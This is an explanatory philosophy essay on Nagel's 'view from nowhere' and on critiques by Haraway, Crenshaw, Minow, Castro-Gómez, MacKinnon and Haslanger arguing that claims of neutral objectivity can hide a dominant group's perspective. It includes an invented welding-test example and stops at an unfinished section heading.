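# The View from Nowhere: Do Claims of Neutral Objectivity Hide a Dominant Perspective?

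## What is the view from nowhere?

"The view from nowhere" is a conception of the world that doesn't depend on any particular point of view. The phrase comes from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986). It now also refers to the ideal that scientists, judges and reporters should describe things as they are, rather than as they look to someone with a particular body, upbringing and place in society. Feminist philosophers and scholars of race and colonialism object that people who claim to meet this ideal often present a dominant group's outlook as neutral. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what the ideal is.

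Someone who comes into a room from a snowy street finds it warm, while someone who comes in from a hot kitchen finds it cold. The thermometer reads 18 degrees. Neither person is wrong about how the room feels, but most of us would say that it has one temperature, whoever is in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* uses much the same example to separate qualities that vary with a person's perspective from qualities that stay constant when the perspective changes, and only the constant ones count as objective.

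### From the warm room to the absolute conception

In *The Limits of Objectivity*, the lectures that preceded his book, Nagel (1979) described three steps by which people get from the feeling of warmth to the temperature.

We begin by noticing that things cause our perceptions by acting on our bodies, which are also physical. The air in the room draws heat out of warm skin faster than out of cold skin, which is why the two visitors disagree.

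Next we notice that whatever in the air makes us feel warm also pushes up the liquid in the thermometer and softens the butter, and would do both if nobody were in the room. So its true nature can be separated from the way it feels to us, and need not resemble that feeling.

Then we try to describe that nature without relying on how it appears to us or to any other kind of perceiver. Physicists have done this for temperature. They explain the temperature of a gas by the average energy of its molecules' motion, without referring to how warm the gas feels.

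The thermometer gets us only as far as the middle step. It registers the air's effect on a liquid instead of a hand, and its scale is based on the freezing and boiling points of water because people found those convenient. Agreement about the reading is good evidence of something independent of the visitors, but the reading is not yet a perspective-free description of it.

This description of the physical world leaves out colours, smells and felt warmth, which philosophers call secondary qualities because they depend on a perceiver's senses. It keeps primary qualities such as size and shape, understood through their mathematical structure. Nagel thought we could keep such a physics even if we lost all our present senses, provided we could still reason and do mathematics. He also thought we might share it with creatures to whom everything looked different. He called the world described this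 way "centerless" because no creature or place in it has a privileged position.

Nagel pointed his listeners to the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who had named this idea the "absolute conception" in a 1978 book on Descartes. Williams argued for it from the nature of knowledge. According to a summary in New Humanist, his argument starts from the claim that knowledge is always of what is there "anyway", whether or not anyone knows it. Suppose that A and B both know something about the world but represent it differently. To explain how both can be looking at one reality, we need a conception of the world that contains A, B and their two representations. But that wider conception is itself a representation, and somebody else may have a rival to it, so the same demand recurs until we have a conception that could include every other.

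Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher and a critic of the idea, quotes Williams's later definition of the absolute conception in his Gifford Lecture *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*. We form this conception by picking out those of our beliefs that represent the world "to the maximum degree independent of our perspective and its peculiarities". Any investigators, even ones very different from us, might arrive at this picture. Williams also required that the picture explain how people could come to have it, and how the other, perspectival pictures are possible. Putnam illustrates this with optics. Elmer stands on a hill and Ermintrude stands below, and each looks tiny to the other. Given their sizes and positions and the laws of optics, anyone can work out why. A good enough physics and physiology would likewise explain why one visitor calls the room warm and the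 other calls it cold.

What the visitors said could still be true. On Williams's view, we know that "grass is green" is true, although beings with other eyes might have no concept of green. He held the same about some moral judgements. Much of the later argument goes wrong when people treat "perspectival" as meaning "mistaken", which Williams never did.

People might want an absolute conception because it would help them settle disagreements and explain, predict and control events. But it is at best one way of getting these things, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes. For example, a group could settle its disagreements by ruling that the person of highest rank is always right. Philosophers also dispute whether any description could meet Williams's standard.

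### Where Nagel stops

Nagel did not claim that anyone, even a physicist, has reached the view from nowhere and now describes the world from it.

For Nagel, objectivity is a method of understanding that comes in degrees. A person steps back from her view of something and forms a new conception, which is partly about the old view and its relation to the world. She can then step back from that conception too. A doctor who allows for her own tiredness has taken a step back, and a doctor who allows for the habits of her whole profession has taken a longer one. Nagel did not think anyone had gone far. The New York Review of Books review of his book quotes him as saying that we are "just at the beginning of our trip outward".

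One passage in the lectures sounds more ambitious. Nagel said that each of us contains an "objective self" that essentially has no point of view, and that looks at the world through one person's life "as through a window". Taken alone, this suggests that everyone already has a view from nowhere, a claim a sceptic has good reason to distrust. But Nagel added that this self develops out of one particular person's perspective, and that in most people it remains largely undeveloped. He was describing a capacity to keep stepping back from one's own perspective, and he named nobody who had stepped back completely.

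The more important limit concerns the mind. The three steps worked for temperature because they treated the feeling of warmth as part of the perceiver, not the air. They can't set the feeling aside in this way when the perceiver's mind is itself the subject. Nagel said that even with a complete theory of a cockroach's sense of taste, we would not know exactly how scrambled eggs taste to the cockroach. He had made the same point about bats in a famous 1974 essay. We can learn everything about how a bat's sonar works and still not know what it is like to perceive by it. He used the term "false objectification", an allusion to Nietzsche, for insisting on the most detached account anyway. Sonia Sedivy's *Nagel* (2009), a survey of his thought, quotes his warning not to "turn objective comprehensibility into a new standard of reality".

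Nagel concluded from this that an objective account has to acknowledge that it is incomplete, but that people should go on extending it, just as mathematicians did not give up axioms on learning that no set of axioms could capture everything. In the preface to a new edition of *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Nagel (2024) complains of readers who misread him as putting the mind beyond science, and says that the reality of consciousness calls for an expansion of scientific ideas. He applied the limit to ethics too, saying in 1979 that some valid values cannot be understood from a neutral standpoint.

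Not all of Nagel's reviewers were persuaded. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books imagined someone who studies Paris for years without going there and is surprised on arrival. We don't conclude from this that the world contains an extra ingredient, the subjective side of Paris, and the reviewer saw no more reason to conclude it about minds. Williams, in his own review, *A Passion for the Beyond*, found it unclear what Nagel could mean by "reality is not just objective reality" if objectivity is a style of understanding and not a way in which some things exist. These are fair objections to Nagel's claims about what the world contains. They do less to undermine his more modest point, the one that bears on neutrality, that a person can know all the impersonal facts about a situation and still fail to grasp something that people inside it grasp easily.

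### Four things "objective" can mean

So far "objective" has meant free of perspective, but people also use the word in other ways. The historian of science Lorraine Daston (1992), in *Objectivity and the Escape from Perspective*, calls current usage "hopelessly but revealingly confused". The word has at least four meanings. A claim may be objective because it is true to the facts. It may be free of perspective, so that it does not depend on who made it or on that person's standpoint. It may be free of values, meaning that nobody's moral or political commitments influenced it (whether scientific research can be like that is a long-running dispute). Or it may come from a fair procedure, one that applies the same rules to every case.

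One of Daston's cases shows that making observations easy to share is a different goal from making them accurate. In the 1860s the French physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey campaigned to replace the physician's senses with recording instruments. A practised physician could feel things in a patient's pulse that a novice would miss. Marey objected that such physicians could not communicate what they had felt, since no definition or metaphor conveys a sensation of touch. He did not object that they were wrong. A machine that traced the pulse on paper gave a result that anyone could inspect, and a poorly paid technician could run it.

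The physician's judgement may be accurate even though it depends on her own touch. The machine's tracing does not depend on who takes the pulse, but it is false if the machine is badly set. A hospital that uses the badly set machine on every patient follows the same rules for all of them and gets wrong answers for all of them. Values are a separate matter, since a physician who badly wants her patient to live can still read the pulse correctly. But however exact the measurement, how fast a pulse must be before a nurse should raise the alarm depends on how much we mind missing a sick patient.

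So someone who answers a charge of bias with "but it's true" or "we followed the procedure" may be right and still not have addressed the charge. Impartiality, which means judging a claim only by the evidence for and against it, whatever one's sympathies, also differs from neutrality, which means favouring none of the competing outlooks or values. A physician who wants her patient to live but still reads the pulse correctly is impartial without being neutral.

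### How old is the ideal?

Daston argues that the different senses of "objective" have different histories, and that the perspective-free sense came late to science. She sets aside whether objectivity exists and whether it is good. Medieval philosophers applied the word to objects of thought, not to things in the outside world, and in 1744 Bishop Berkeley still used it for what we perceive. Kant revived it as a technical term. Daston finds no contrast between objective nature and the subjective self that a modern reader would recognise until Coleridge in 1817. These dates are rough, because her citations are few and, she admits, chosen more or less at random. Nobody in them speaks of escaping from a point of view.

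She finds that language in eighteenth-century writing on taste and morals. David Hume advised the critic to forget, if possible, "my individual being, and my peculiar circumstances". He wanted a critic who could take up the point of view the work called for, rather than one with no point of view. Adam Smith went further in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), where the impartial spectator begins as an ordinary bystander who sympathises with each party and becomes an inner judge who stands above them all.

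Scientists of the time had little use for such a figure and judged a report by the skill and standing of the person who made it. When members of the Académie des Sciences in Paris could not reproduce the glowing barometers of the mathematician Johann Bernoulli, the academy's secretary blamed the oddity of nature rather than doubt so eminent a witness. Yet many reports of falling meteorites failed to persuade the academy because the witnesses were illiterate peasants. This is a reason to doubt that the perspective-free ideal is purely a tool of the powerful, since the older rules openly took a witness's rank into account.

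In the middle of the nineteenth century, researchers began to exchange measurements with strangers across borders and languages, and to run laboratories whose staff differed widely in training. They needed results that did not depend on who had taken them, and came to admire what Daston calls the "interchangeable and therefore featureless observer". This ideal left less room for skill. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician, urged scientists to divide up their work as manufacturers did, and cited a French colleague who had given the calculation of logarithm tables to people who could only add and subtract. Observers also stopped reporting whether they had a head cold or whether the telescope wobbled, which was information that others could have used. Daston thinks the ideal draws its force more from the moral appeal of self-denial than from any proof that it brings us closer to reality.

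Daston's dating conflicts with Williams's, since he found the absolute conception already in Descartes, two centuries earlier. She replies that such readings project a modern idea onto the past, because Descartes worried about errors common to all humans, not the quirks of individuals. John Cottingham raises a related doubt in *Pure Enquiry, the Absolute Conception, and Convergence*. Williams said that reality, for Descartes, is the world as it seems to God, but Descartes's God understands the world and wills it in a single act, so he is not a spectator. Even so, Descartes wanted to describe matter mathematically, without the qualities our senses add to it. Two ideals have probably merged here, and Nagel's third step requires both. The older is to describe the world as it would be without human senses, and the newer is to keep the individual observer out of the report.

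Arriving late does not discredit an ideal, and the history leaves open the two questions that divide the debate. One is whether anyone can be neutral, that is, describe or judge the world without favouring any of the competing outlooks. The other is whether neutrality is desirable, and answering one question does not settle the other. Someone might think that neutrality is out of reach but still worth approaching, as Nagel thought of complete objectivity. Someone else might think that people can easily be neutral, for instance between a bully and his victim, but ought not to be.

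## How can one group's outlook pass for no outlook?

Suppose a school closes on Sundays and for two weeks around Christmas. The head teacher sincerely says that the calendar takes no account of anybody's religion. When a Muslim family asks for a day off at Eid, she replies that the school can't make special arrangements for particular faiths. She sees the family's request as religious and the calendar as neutral.

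Nobody in this story is lying or wishes the family ill. The day off and the long break follow the Christian year, but people who grew up with them think of them simply as the weekend and the holidays. The head teacher ends up favouring Christianity while trying not to favour any faith. Critics of neutral objectivity think that scientists, lawyers and scholars of other cultures do the same on a larger scale.

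### The charge as an argument

The critics seldom set out their reasoning in steps, but much of it fits this pattern:

1. Everyone who investigates or judges something does so from a social position, and that position supplies some of their assumptions about what is normal and what matters.
2. When a dominant group (one with social power, whose outlook passes for common sense) shares an assumption, its members rarely notice that it is an assumption.
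3. A norm of neutrality tells people to keep out of their judgements whatever favours a particular outlook, and in practice they keep out only what they notice.
4. So people who follow the norm let the dominant group's assumptions through, while they notice other groups' assumptions and label them as bias.
5. So the norm favours the dominant group, although the people who follow it take the result to be neutral.

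Every inquirer has a position, almost by definition, since a person with no body, language or upbringing couldn't inquire into anything. Whether that position affects a particular judgement is an empirical question. A surveyor's religion probably doesn't affect how she measures a field, but it may affect her views about who should inherit it.

The argument depends most on another empirical claim, that dominant groups overlook their own assumptions. This is plausible because people usually discover an assumption when somebody contradicts it. A Christian child in a mostly Christian town may never hear anyone ask why the school closes on Sunday, while a Muslim classmate knows that it opens on Friday. But some dominant groups state their assumptions openly. A country with an established church does not hide its preference, so it can't be guilty of false neutrality, though the arrangement may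 have other faults. The argument needs evidence on this point, and psychologists have run experiments on who counts as neutral.

Conceptual analysis can show what a norm of neutrality demands, but not how people apply it. The head teacher could have looked for assumptions she hadn't noticed, for instance by asking families of other faiths to read through the calendar with her. The argument therefore counts against neutrality as people commonly practise it. It would count against the norm itself only if nobody could ever find such assumptions by looking, which is a much stronger claim.

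If one group's assumptions go unnoticed and other groups' do not, the outcome favours that group, so it is not neutral. Those assumptions may still be true. The argument doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith, so "I was trying to be fair" does not answer it.

### The god trick

The best-known name for the illusion is the "god trick of seeing everything from nowhere", from *Situated Knowledges* by the American feminist theorist Donna Haraway (1988). She chose vision as her metaphor because people often use it for detachment. A person can look at something without touching it or, apparently, being involved with it. But eyes belong to bodies, which Haraway says she learned partly while walking her dogs and wondering how the world looks to an animal with few retinal cells for colour and a large area of its brain devoted to smell.

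Haraway makes the same point about machines. A volume for the hundredth anniversary of the National Geographic Society closed with chapters on space and "Inner Space", which showed the outer planets and immune cells fighting off viruses as if readers were looking straight at them. Technicians had assembled the planet pictures from digital signals and enhanced their colours, and had made the cell pictures with lasers and electron microscopes that work outside the range of human sight. Haraway doesn't call the pictures fake, but she objects that people made a great many choices to produce them and then presented them as though no one had chosen anything.

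A defender of the absolute conception can reply that an astronomer who knows how the technicians assigned the colours can allow for them, just as anyone who knows some optics can work out why Elmer and Ermintrude look tiny to each other. That works for the astronomer, but the book's reader doesn't know how the colours got there, and the presentation gives her no reason to ask. Haraway's objection is also partly moral. She calls claims that come from no identifiable place "irresponsible", meaning that nobody can call them to account.

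Haraway's idea of the unmarked category explains why some people's views pass as neutral more easily than others'. An unmarked category is a group that people treat as the default, so they label other groups' perspectives but not that group's. Newspapers report on "football" and on "women's football", and a reviewer may describe one writer as a novelist and another as a Black novelist. Haraway says that the gaze from nowhere lets the unmarked category, by which she means the positions of "Man and White", claim "the power to see and not be seen".

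To see without being seen, in this sense, is to describe and classify other people while nobody explains your beliefs by the sort of person you are. If the Black novelist and the reviewer disagree about a book on slavery, readers may put her opinion down to her race, but most will not think to do the same with his. She then has to defend both her opinion and her fitness to hold one. Haraway joked that feminists had become the "special-interest groups" of the theory of knowledge, a label from Reagan-era politics which implies that everyone else acts in the general interest.

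Haraway thinks people without power often see better than those with it, because people subjected to the god trick have a decent chance of spotting it. But she warns of "a serious danger of romanticizing and/or appropriating the vision of the less powerful". Seeing from below is hard to learn, she says, and the positions of subjugated people are not "innocent", so others should criticise and interpret their views like anyone else's. Nobody sees critically just by being a woman or a colonised person, since people don't see even themselves clearly. Some members of subordinate groups also scramble to reach the unmarked position, where they too can disappear from view. Standpoint theorists, whose work she draws on, have tried to say when a social position does help someone see.

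Haraway argues for what she calls situated knowledge, which comes openly from a particular social and bodily position, and she insists that it can give faithful accounts of a real world. She does not want to replace one group's privileged view with another's, and she also rejects relativism, which she treats as a second god trick.

Haraway's case relies too heavily on the metaphor of vision. An eye always sees from somewhere, and what it sees changes when it moves, but it's less clear that this is true of everything people know. Two mathematicians with different upbringings in different countries can check the same proof and find the same mistake. Haraway would probably point to how they came to care about that theorem and who paid for their training. These are fair points about the mathematicians, but they don't make the mistake a matter of perspective.

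### Perspectivelessness in the law school

In the same year, Kimberlé Crenshaw (1988) described a similar illusion in American law schools in *Toward a Race-Conscious Pedagogy in Legal Education*. She called the dominant way of teaching law "perspectivelessness", because professors and students act as if they could weigh rules and arguments from a stance with no cultural, political or class character.

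Crenshaw's main example is a class on property. A lessee, who rents another person's property, may have to pay for damage to it during the lease. The professor asks the students to apply this rule to a slave who died while working under a lessee's supervision and whose owner is suing for the loss. If the slave counts as chattel, meaning movable property, the owner will recover his money. If the slave counts as a human agent, the lessee will probably owe less, because the slave's own actions may have contributed to the death. Courts faced this question, and Crenshaw cites a Georgia case from 1853.

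Neither answer helps the dead man, and recognising that he was human only saves money for the person in charge of him when he died. A student can get full marks for choosing between the two without asking why a court should treat a person as property at all.

If an African-American student whose ancestors were slaves answers the question as the professor put it, she has to set aside what she knows and feels about the rule and become what Crenshaw calls a "colorless" legal analyst. If she says that the question takes for granted that people can be property, her classmates may think she is being emotional and biased instead of thinking like a lawyer. Her white classmates can also find slavery abhorrent, but nobody will attribute their objection to their race.

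Lawyers have to understand rules they detest, and a professor can apply a rule in class without endorsing it. Crenshaw objects to classes in which the professor gives students no opening to question the framework, but she doesn't ask professors to drop such rules. She also concedes that the example is probably rare, since few property courses cover the law of slavery.

Crenshaw's next, more ordinary example comes from criminal procedure classes, where students learn to ask whether a police officer had reasonable grounds for suspicion. Professors often build the exercise around a Black person in a white neighbourhood. Students must answer from the officer's point of view, so a Black student has to look at herself from outside and decide whether her presence on that street would justify her arrest. Crenshaw gives two parallel cases. A Chicana student must judge an immigration agent's decision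 to stop a car of Latino passengers, and a Japanese-American student must consider whether her parents' wartime internment was reasonable.

The police example is especially useful because the question is explicitly about how things looked to the officer. But once the class agrees that his suspicion was "reasonable", the finding sounds as if it would hold for any observer, even though the people who live with the suspicion had no part in deciding what is reasonable.

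Crenshaw's minority students still face the problem when a professor asks for their point of view. In a class on whether a racial insult can count as provocation in a homicide case, the professor may ask a Black student how it feels to hear one. After she answers, the rest of the class debates what the law should be, treating her contribution as testimony from an interested party and their own as analysis. This puts her in a double bind, because she loses credibility if she brings her race into the discussion and has to omit part of what she knows if she doesn't.

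A real case in one of Crenshaw's footnotes illustrates this better than her classroom examples. The law professor Patricia Williams wrote an article about a New York boutique that had shut her out because she was Black. The law review's editors deleted every reference to her race, on the grounds that a writer's physical appearance was irrelevant. Without those references, the story made no sense. The deletions let readers assume that the narrator was white, though the editors probably thought they were making the article neutral.

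Crenshaw extends the point from classrooms to courts. In *City of Mobile v. Bolden* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld a citywide voting system under which no Black candidate had ever won office. The leading opinion found too little proof of intent to discriminate. Crenshaw argues that searching for a guilty official takes the perspective of the accused. A court could instead take the community's perspective and ask what conditions keep it subordinate. In 1982, Congress changed the test under the Voting Rights Act to require courts to consider all the circumstances. The change shows that the earlier test was a choice, though it doesn't settle which test is fairer. A judge could defend the search for intent by arguing that the law should punish only wrongdoers, a moral argument that people of any race can make or reject.

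Crenshaw says her ideas come from watching classrooms as a student and as a teacher, and that none of them rests on empirical research. In a note she adds that her contrasts between Black and white students are generalisations, compelling only as far as they seem plausible. Her description of the double bind seems true and is precise enough for others to test, but she doesn't know how many classrooms it fits.

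### Different from whom?

Crenshaw's white students see their classmates' views as racial and their own as general. The American legal scholar Martha Minow (1987), in *Justice Engendered*, traces this kind of mistake to how people make comparisons. Judges had measured sex discrimination claims against an unstated male norm, and by claiming to be neutral they hid it. She wanted lawyers to look for unstated norms in cases about religion, race, disability and age too.

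A person can only be different from somebody else, just as a thing can only be to the left of something else. If I say that a wheelchair user has special needs because she can't get into the library, I am comparing her with people who walk. The architect met their needs by building steps, and nobody calls the steps a special provision. If the library had a ramp, she would have no special need at the door.

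Minow set out the assumptions behind the mistake more fully in a later book, *Making All the Difference* (1990). *Inessentially Speaking (Is There Politics After Postmodernism?)*, Allan Hutchinson's 1991 review of the book, lists five. People treat a difference as a feature of one person when it is a relation between two. They leave the point of reference unstated, so it seems natural. They assume the person judging has no perspective, though a perspective that many people share is still a perspective. They ignore how things look to the person they are judging, or assume they have already allowed for it. And they take existing social and economic arrangements as neutral, so any change seems a favour to someone.

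These assumptions create what Minow calls the dilemma of difference. At the school with the Christian calendar, the head teacher can refuse the day off at Eid, which leaves the Muslim children worse off, or grant it as an exception, which marks them out as unusual. She can't avoid both as long as she takes the calendar for granted. The dilemma becomes easier if she treats the calendar as an arrangement that suits some families better than others. She may still keep Sunday as the day off because most of her pupils want it, but she can then give that as her reason.

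Minow applied the same criticism to her fellow feminists, observing that they had often assumed the typical woman is white, middle-class, heterosexual, Christian and able-bodied. A group can therefore be marked in one comparison and unmarked in another. This complicates the idea of a single dominant perspective, because someone who feels the unfairness of one unstated norm may be relying on another.

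This part of the charge needs the least evidence. Logically, a comparison has two terms, so if a speaker names only one, it is always fair to ask for the other. But this logic covers only comparisons, and it doesn't show that the missing term is always a dominant group. "She is tall" also leaves out a point of reference, which may simply be the national average.

### The zero point

Decolonial thinkers, many of them from Latin America, argue that the ways of thinking established under European colonial rule outlasted the empires. They apply the charge to science as a whole. The Colombian philosopher Santiago Castro-Gómez does so in a chapter of *El giro decolonial* (2007), which he edited with Ramón Grosfoguel. He describes an ideal observer who gives up every actual place of observation, one after another, and moves to a platform that nobody else can observe. The observer expects certainty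 from this "zero point". To reach it, he must put aside smells, tastes and colours, as in Nagel's three steps, and also every cultural tradition.

Castro-Gómez thinks the trouble starts with the second requirement. From the zero point, any knowledge tied to a tradition looks like mere opinion, an obstacle for science to overcome. Only knowledge that follows the right methods counts as legitimate, and people at the zero point decide which methods are right. They make the rules and judge by them, but believe the rules have no author. Castro-Gómez calls this attitude "hybris", the Greek word for the arrogance of mortals who behave like gods.

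He ties the zero point to European expansion in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and says it was part of colonial rule from the start rather than an excuse made up afterwards. By the middle of the eighteenth century, he argues, Europeans believed they had the one form of knowledge that could judge all others. They placed themselves in the present and everyone else at some earlier stage. His example is an Indigenous doctor and a Harvard-trained surgeon, who live at the same time and may drink coffee together, but from the zero point the doctor belongs to the past.

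*Zero-point Hubris* is about New Granada, a Spanish colony centred on what is now Colombia. Enlightenment thinkers there, who were criollos (American-born people of Spanish descent), ranked the Black, Indigenous and mixed-race peoples around them at the bottom. In *Epistemic Disobedience, Independent Thought and De-Colonial Freedom*, the Argentine scholar Walter Mignolo (2009) finds a milder version in modern universities, where some countries were treated as the unmarked category. Colleagues used to expect a scholar from Latin America to talk about Latin America, but they never expected a scholar from Germany or France to talk only about home.

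The historical argument is weaker than the examples. Daston dates the ideal of the featureless observer to long after the conquest of the Americas. Even if the dates matched, that would show only that colonists found the ideal useful, and people can misuse a sound method.

The doctor and the surgeon raise a harder problem. If the surgeon dismisses an Indigenous remedy because it is traditional, she judges it by who uses it. That is a failure of impartiality, and any defender of scientific objectivity should say so. But if she tests it carefully on many patients and finds that it does nothing, it is harder to say whether she has hidden a perspective. Castro-Gómez could answer that her test counts only the effects her own tradition recognises. This might be a good answer if the remedy is meant to reconcile a sick man with his family, but a bad one if it is meant to bring down his fever. Castro-Gómez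 wants universities to widen what counts as knowledge, so that Indigenous and Western medicine can meet there as equals. He doesn't reject modern science, and he says he isn't promoting a new obscurantism. But he doesn't say how universities should proceed when the two kinds of medicine disagree about whether a remedy lowers a fever.

### Some, most or all?

These writers agree that claims to neutrality can hide a perspective, but they might mean that some do, that most do, or that all must.

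One good example, such as the law review's treatment of Patricia Williams, is enough to show that some claims of neutral objectivity hide a dominant perspective. Few people would deny this much, and the critics all go further. Haraway says that showing bias in science "proved too easy anyhow".

Examples can't establish that most claims of neutrality hide a dominant perspective, because critics naturally choose cases that illustrate the point. Establishing it would take a fair sample of such claims and some way of telling which of them hide something. Crenshaw comes near this claim when she says that what people take to be objective or neutral is "often" the outlook of the white middle class, though "often" need not mean more than half the time. Minow makes a claim of about the same strength within law, presenting the unstated male norm as the usual way of thinking rather than an occasional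 lapse.

To show that every such claim must hide a perspective, a critic needs an argument about the nature of inquiry. Haraway gives one when she says that all vision is embodied and that "only partial perspective promises objective vision". Castro-Gómez gives another when he says that any observation already involves the observer in the experiment, and Mignolo calls the assumption of a detached observer untenable. Crenshaw also says in one passage that legal analysis, like other kinds of analysis, is grounded in a perspective. This is compatible with her "often", because she thinks that every analysis has some perspective and that in American law schools it is often that of the white middle class. On her view, a Black professor who claimed to teach from no perspective would also be mistaken, but he might not be passing off the dominant perspective as neutral.

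The five-step argument starts from the fact that every inquirer has a position. To conclude "all must", it would also need the premise that this position always shapes what the inquirer says. The two visitors to the warm room have different positions, yet both read 18 degrees on the thermometer.

A critic can reply that the visitors' interests decided what they measured. One of Crenshaw's examples strengthens this reply. Tax courses spend time on capital gains, gifts and inheritances, which she associates with white, middle-class lives, and she thinks minority families might more often ask whether the state taxes pensions and welfare benefits. A professor could explain the rules on capital gains without error, and the course's list of topics would still reflect one group's concerns. It is quite plausible that every inquiry has a perspective in its choice of questions, since nobody can ask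 everything, but much less plausible that every answer has one.

The strongest conclusion, that every claim is made from some perspective, also somewhat weakens the charge. If it is true, the Black student, her white classmate and Crenshaw are all in the same situation. The classroom is unfair because people notice the Black student's perspective and overlook her classmate's. This explanation rests on empirical claims about who notices what, and it could be true even if some people sometimes manage to be neutral.

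## Can a rule of objectivity make inequality look natural?

An observer can mislead people even when he describes exactly what he sees. If powerful people have made others behave in a certain way, readers may take his report of that behavior as a discovery about the others' nature.

The American legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon built her account of objectivity on this problem in the 1980s. Feminists use "objectification" to mean seeing or treating a person, usually a woman, as an object, and MacKinnon argued that objectivity and objectification are part of the same practice. The University of Oxford's *Feminist Epistemology* (2012), from a philosophy reading group, quotes her conclusion that "to look at the world objectively is to objectify it".

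MacKinnon distinguished sex, which is biological, from gender, which is social. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Objectification* explains that, on her view, women as a group are the people whom men objectify. She compared a woman in this position to a cup, which people value for its looks and its use. But a person, unlike a cup, may change because of what people think of her. If women lose their jobs or their safety when they stand up to men, many will be compliant. Someone who then observes them without taking sides will find plenty of evidence that women are compliant.

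MacKinnon granted that researchers can learn a good deal from data about men's power over women. She didn't think data could show that things might be different, because an observer who counts only what exists won't count an alternative nobody has tried.

Her conclusion is too broad as it stands, because an astronomer who measures the orbit of Mars doesn't make Mars submit to anything. So the link between objectivity and objectification must depend on further conditions.

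### Haslanger's four principles

The American philosopher Sally Haslanger worked out those conditions in *On Being Objective and Being Objectified* (1993), where she adopts MacKinnon's picture of the objectifier. A student summary from Middlebury College, *Feminist Perspectives on Objectification*, lists what this picture involves. Men view and treat women as objects of their desire. They want women to be submissive and force them to submit. They also believe that women are in fact submissive, and that they are so by nature.

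Power explains why the women submit, but it doesn't explain why anyone should think that they do so by nature. Haslanger's answer is that people can reach this belief by following a respectable-looking rule, which she calls the norm of assumed objectivity. In notes for a course at Middlebury College, the instructor, Professor Khalifa, breaks it into four principles. In plain words, they are:

1. Epistemic neutrality: if a regularity in how something behaves is genuine, put it down to that thing's nature.
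2. Practical neutrality: adjust your decisions and actions to suit the natures of things.
3. Absolute aperspectivity: count a regularity as genuine if, and only if, you observed it in normal circumstances, your social position didn't affect what you observed, and you didn't influence the behaviour yourself.
4. Assumed aperspectivity: whenever you observe a regularity, assume that all of those conditions hold.

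A gardener might follow all four without trouble. She notices that her ferns scorch in full sun, decides that ferns need shade, and plants the next ones under a tree. She never asks whether the circumstances were normal, and it doesn't matter.

Without assumed aperspectivity, the principles make up what Haslanger calls absolute objectivity, and Khalifa thinks they certainly figure in much of science. They are demanding because an observer must establish that the conditions hold before she draws any conclusion about a thing's nature. Assumed aperspectivity lets her take the conditions for granted, which is tempting because nobody has time to check everything. She then treats every regularity she sees as a fact about nature.

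### A welding test

Suppose a shipyard lets anyone take its welding test but admits only men to its training course. In one year, 200 men and 200 women take the test. The figures below are invented.

| | Took the test | Passed | Pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men who had taken the course | 160 | 120 | 75% |
| Men who had not | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| All men | 200 | 128 | 64% |
| Women, none of whom had taken the course | 200 | 40 | 20% |

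An inspector looks only at the totals and sees that men pass more than three times as often as women. Following assumed aperspectivity, he supposes that nothing unusual lies behind the difference and counts it as genuine. By epistemic neutrality, he concludes that women naturally lack a talent for welding, and by practical neutrality, he advises the yard not to waste training places on them. The yard keeps its ban, the next year's results look the same, and he takes them as confirmation.

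The inspector did the arithmetic correctly. There is also nothing wrong with adjusting our plans to what things are really like, as the gardener did with her ferns. The inference fails at assumed aperspectivity, when the inspector takes for granted that the circumstances were normal. If he had checked, he would have learned about the course and compared the women with the untrained men, who passed at exactly the same rate as the women.

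Absolute aperspectivity is not a complete safeguard either. It rules out the conclusion for the manager who imposed the ban, since he influenced the results himself. But the inspector didn't impose it, so whether the conclusion is ruled out for him depends on what counts as "normal circumstances". If no yard in the country has ever trained women, he may sincerely think that the ban is normal, just as the head teacher thought her Christian calendar was. Men are the unmarked category here, and he may not see their training as an advantage. MacKinnon's point about untried alternatives is strongest in cases like this.

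### Is reason male?

Haslanger wrote her essay for *A Mind of One's Own*, a collection whose editors, Antony and Witt, asked whether feminists should keep the traditional ideals of reason and objectivity. Some feminists had argued that these ideals exclude whatever people have thought of as feminine. Others, including MacKinnon, thought a rational stance is itself a stance of domination. Haslanger accepts part of MacKinnon's case and rejects the rest.

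Haslanger uses a paring knife to explain how a norm can suit a role. A good paring knife has a sharp blade because that helps it peel fruit, but having a sharp blade doesn't make something a paring knife, since razors have them too. In the same way, assumed objectivity helps a man succeed as an objectifier, because it lets him regard the submission he has forced on women as natural. She therefore calls the norm "weakly gendered", meaning that it serves people in a role that men have usually occupied.

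MacKinnon makes the stronger claim that following the norm is enough to make someone an objectifier. Haslanger denies this. An objectifier needs power over other people and a desire that they submit, and someone can follow all four principles without having either.

But she thinks that in an unequal society, following the norm is enough to make someone a "collaborator", who shares the objectifier's beliefs about women but lacks his desire, his power or both. The inspector may be one, though he has nothing against women and gains nothing from the ban. A woman can be one too, if she concludes from what she sees around her that women, herself included, are naturally submissive.

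The Middlebury College class raised two problems with these categories. One student pointed out that good manners help people succeed both as "ladies" and as "gentlemen", so they would count as weakly gendered, a label that tells us little here. Khalifa notes that assumed objectivity will help anyone who benefits from the existing order, "gendered or otherwise". This seems right, and it extends Haslanger's argument beyond gender. An inspector could misread the test results of a caste or a race by the same steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Metaphysics* describes a wider theme in feminist work, that people sustain social hierarchies through myths about their natural basis.

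The other problem is that, under the right background conditions, following almost any norm can be enough to put someone in a bad role. In a police state, a train driver may help with deportations just by being punctual, but that is hardly an objection to punctuality. Khalifa thinks the idea becomes trivial unless Haslanger says more precisely which conditions count.

She can reply that gender inequality is real, not something a philosopher invented to get the result. But then the inequality is at fault as well as the norm, as she allows. She says that where the law makes investigative journalists criminals, people should keep admiring good journalists and try to change the law. Likewise, lifting the ban in the shipyard would do more good than any amount of suspicion towards test results.

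Haslanger does not challenge reason itself. She says that her essay takes some minimal norms of reasoning for granted, and she finds it peculiar to hold a reasoned debate about whether reason is legitimate. She adds that women can use standards of reason against the dogmas that keep them down. A woman who wants a place on the welding course can use the results of the 40 untrained men to make a strong case, but only to people who care about evidence.

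### When people make their own beliefs true

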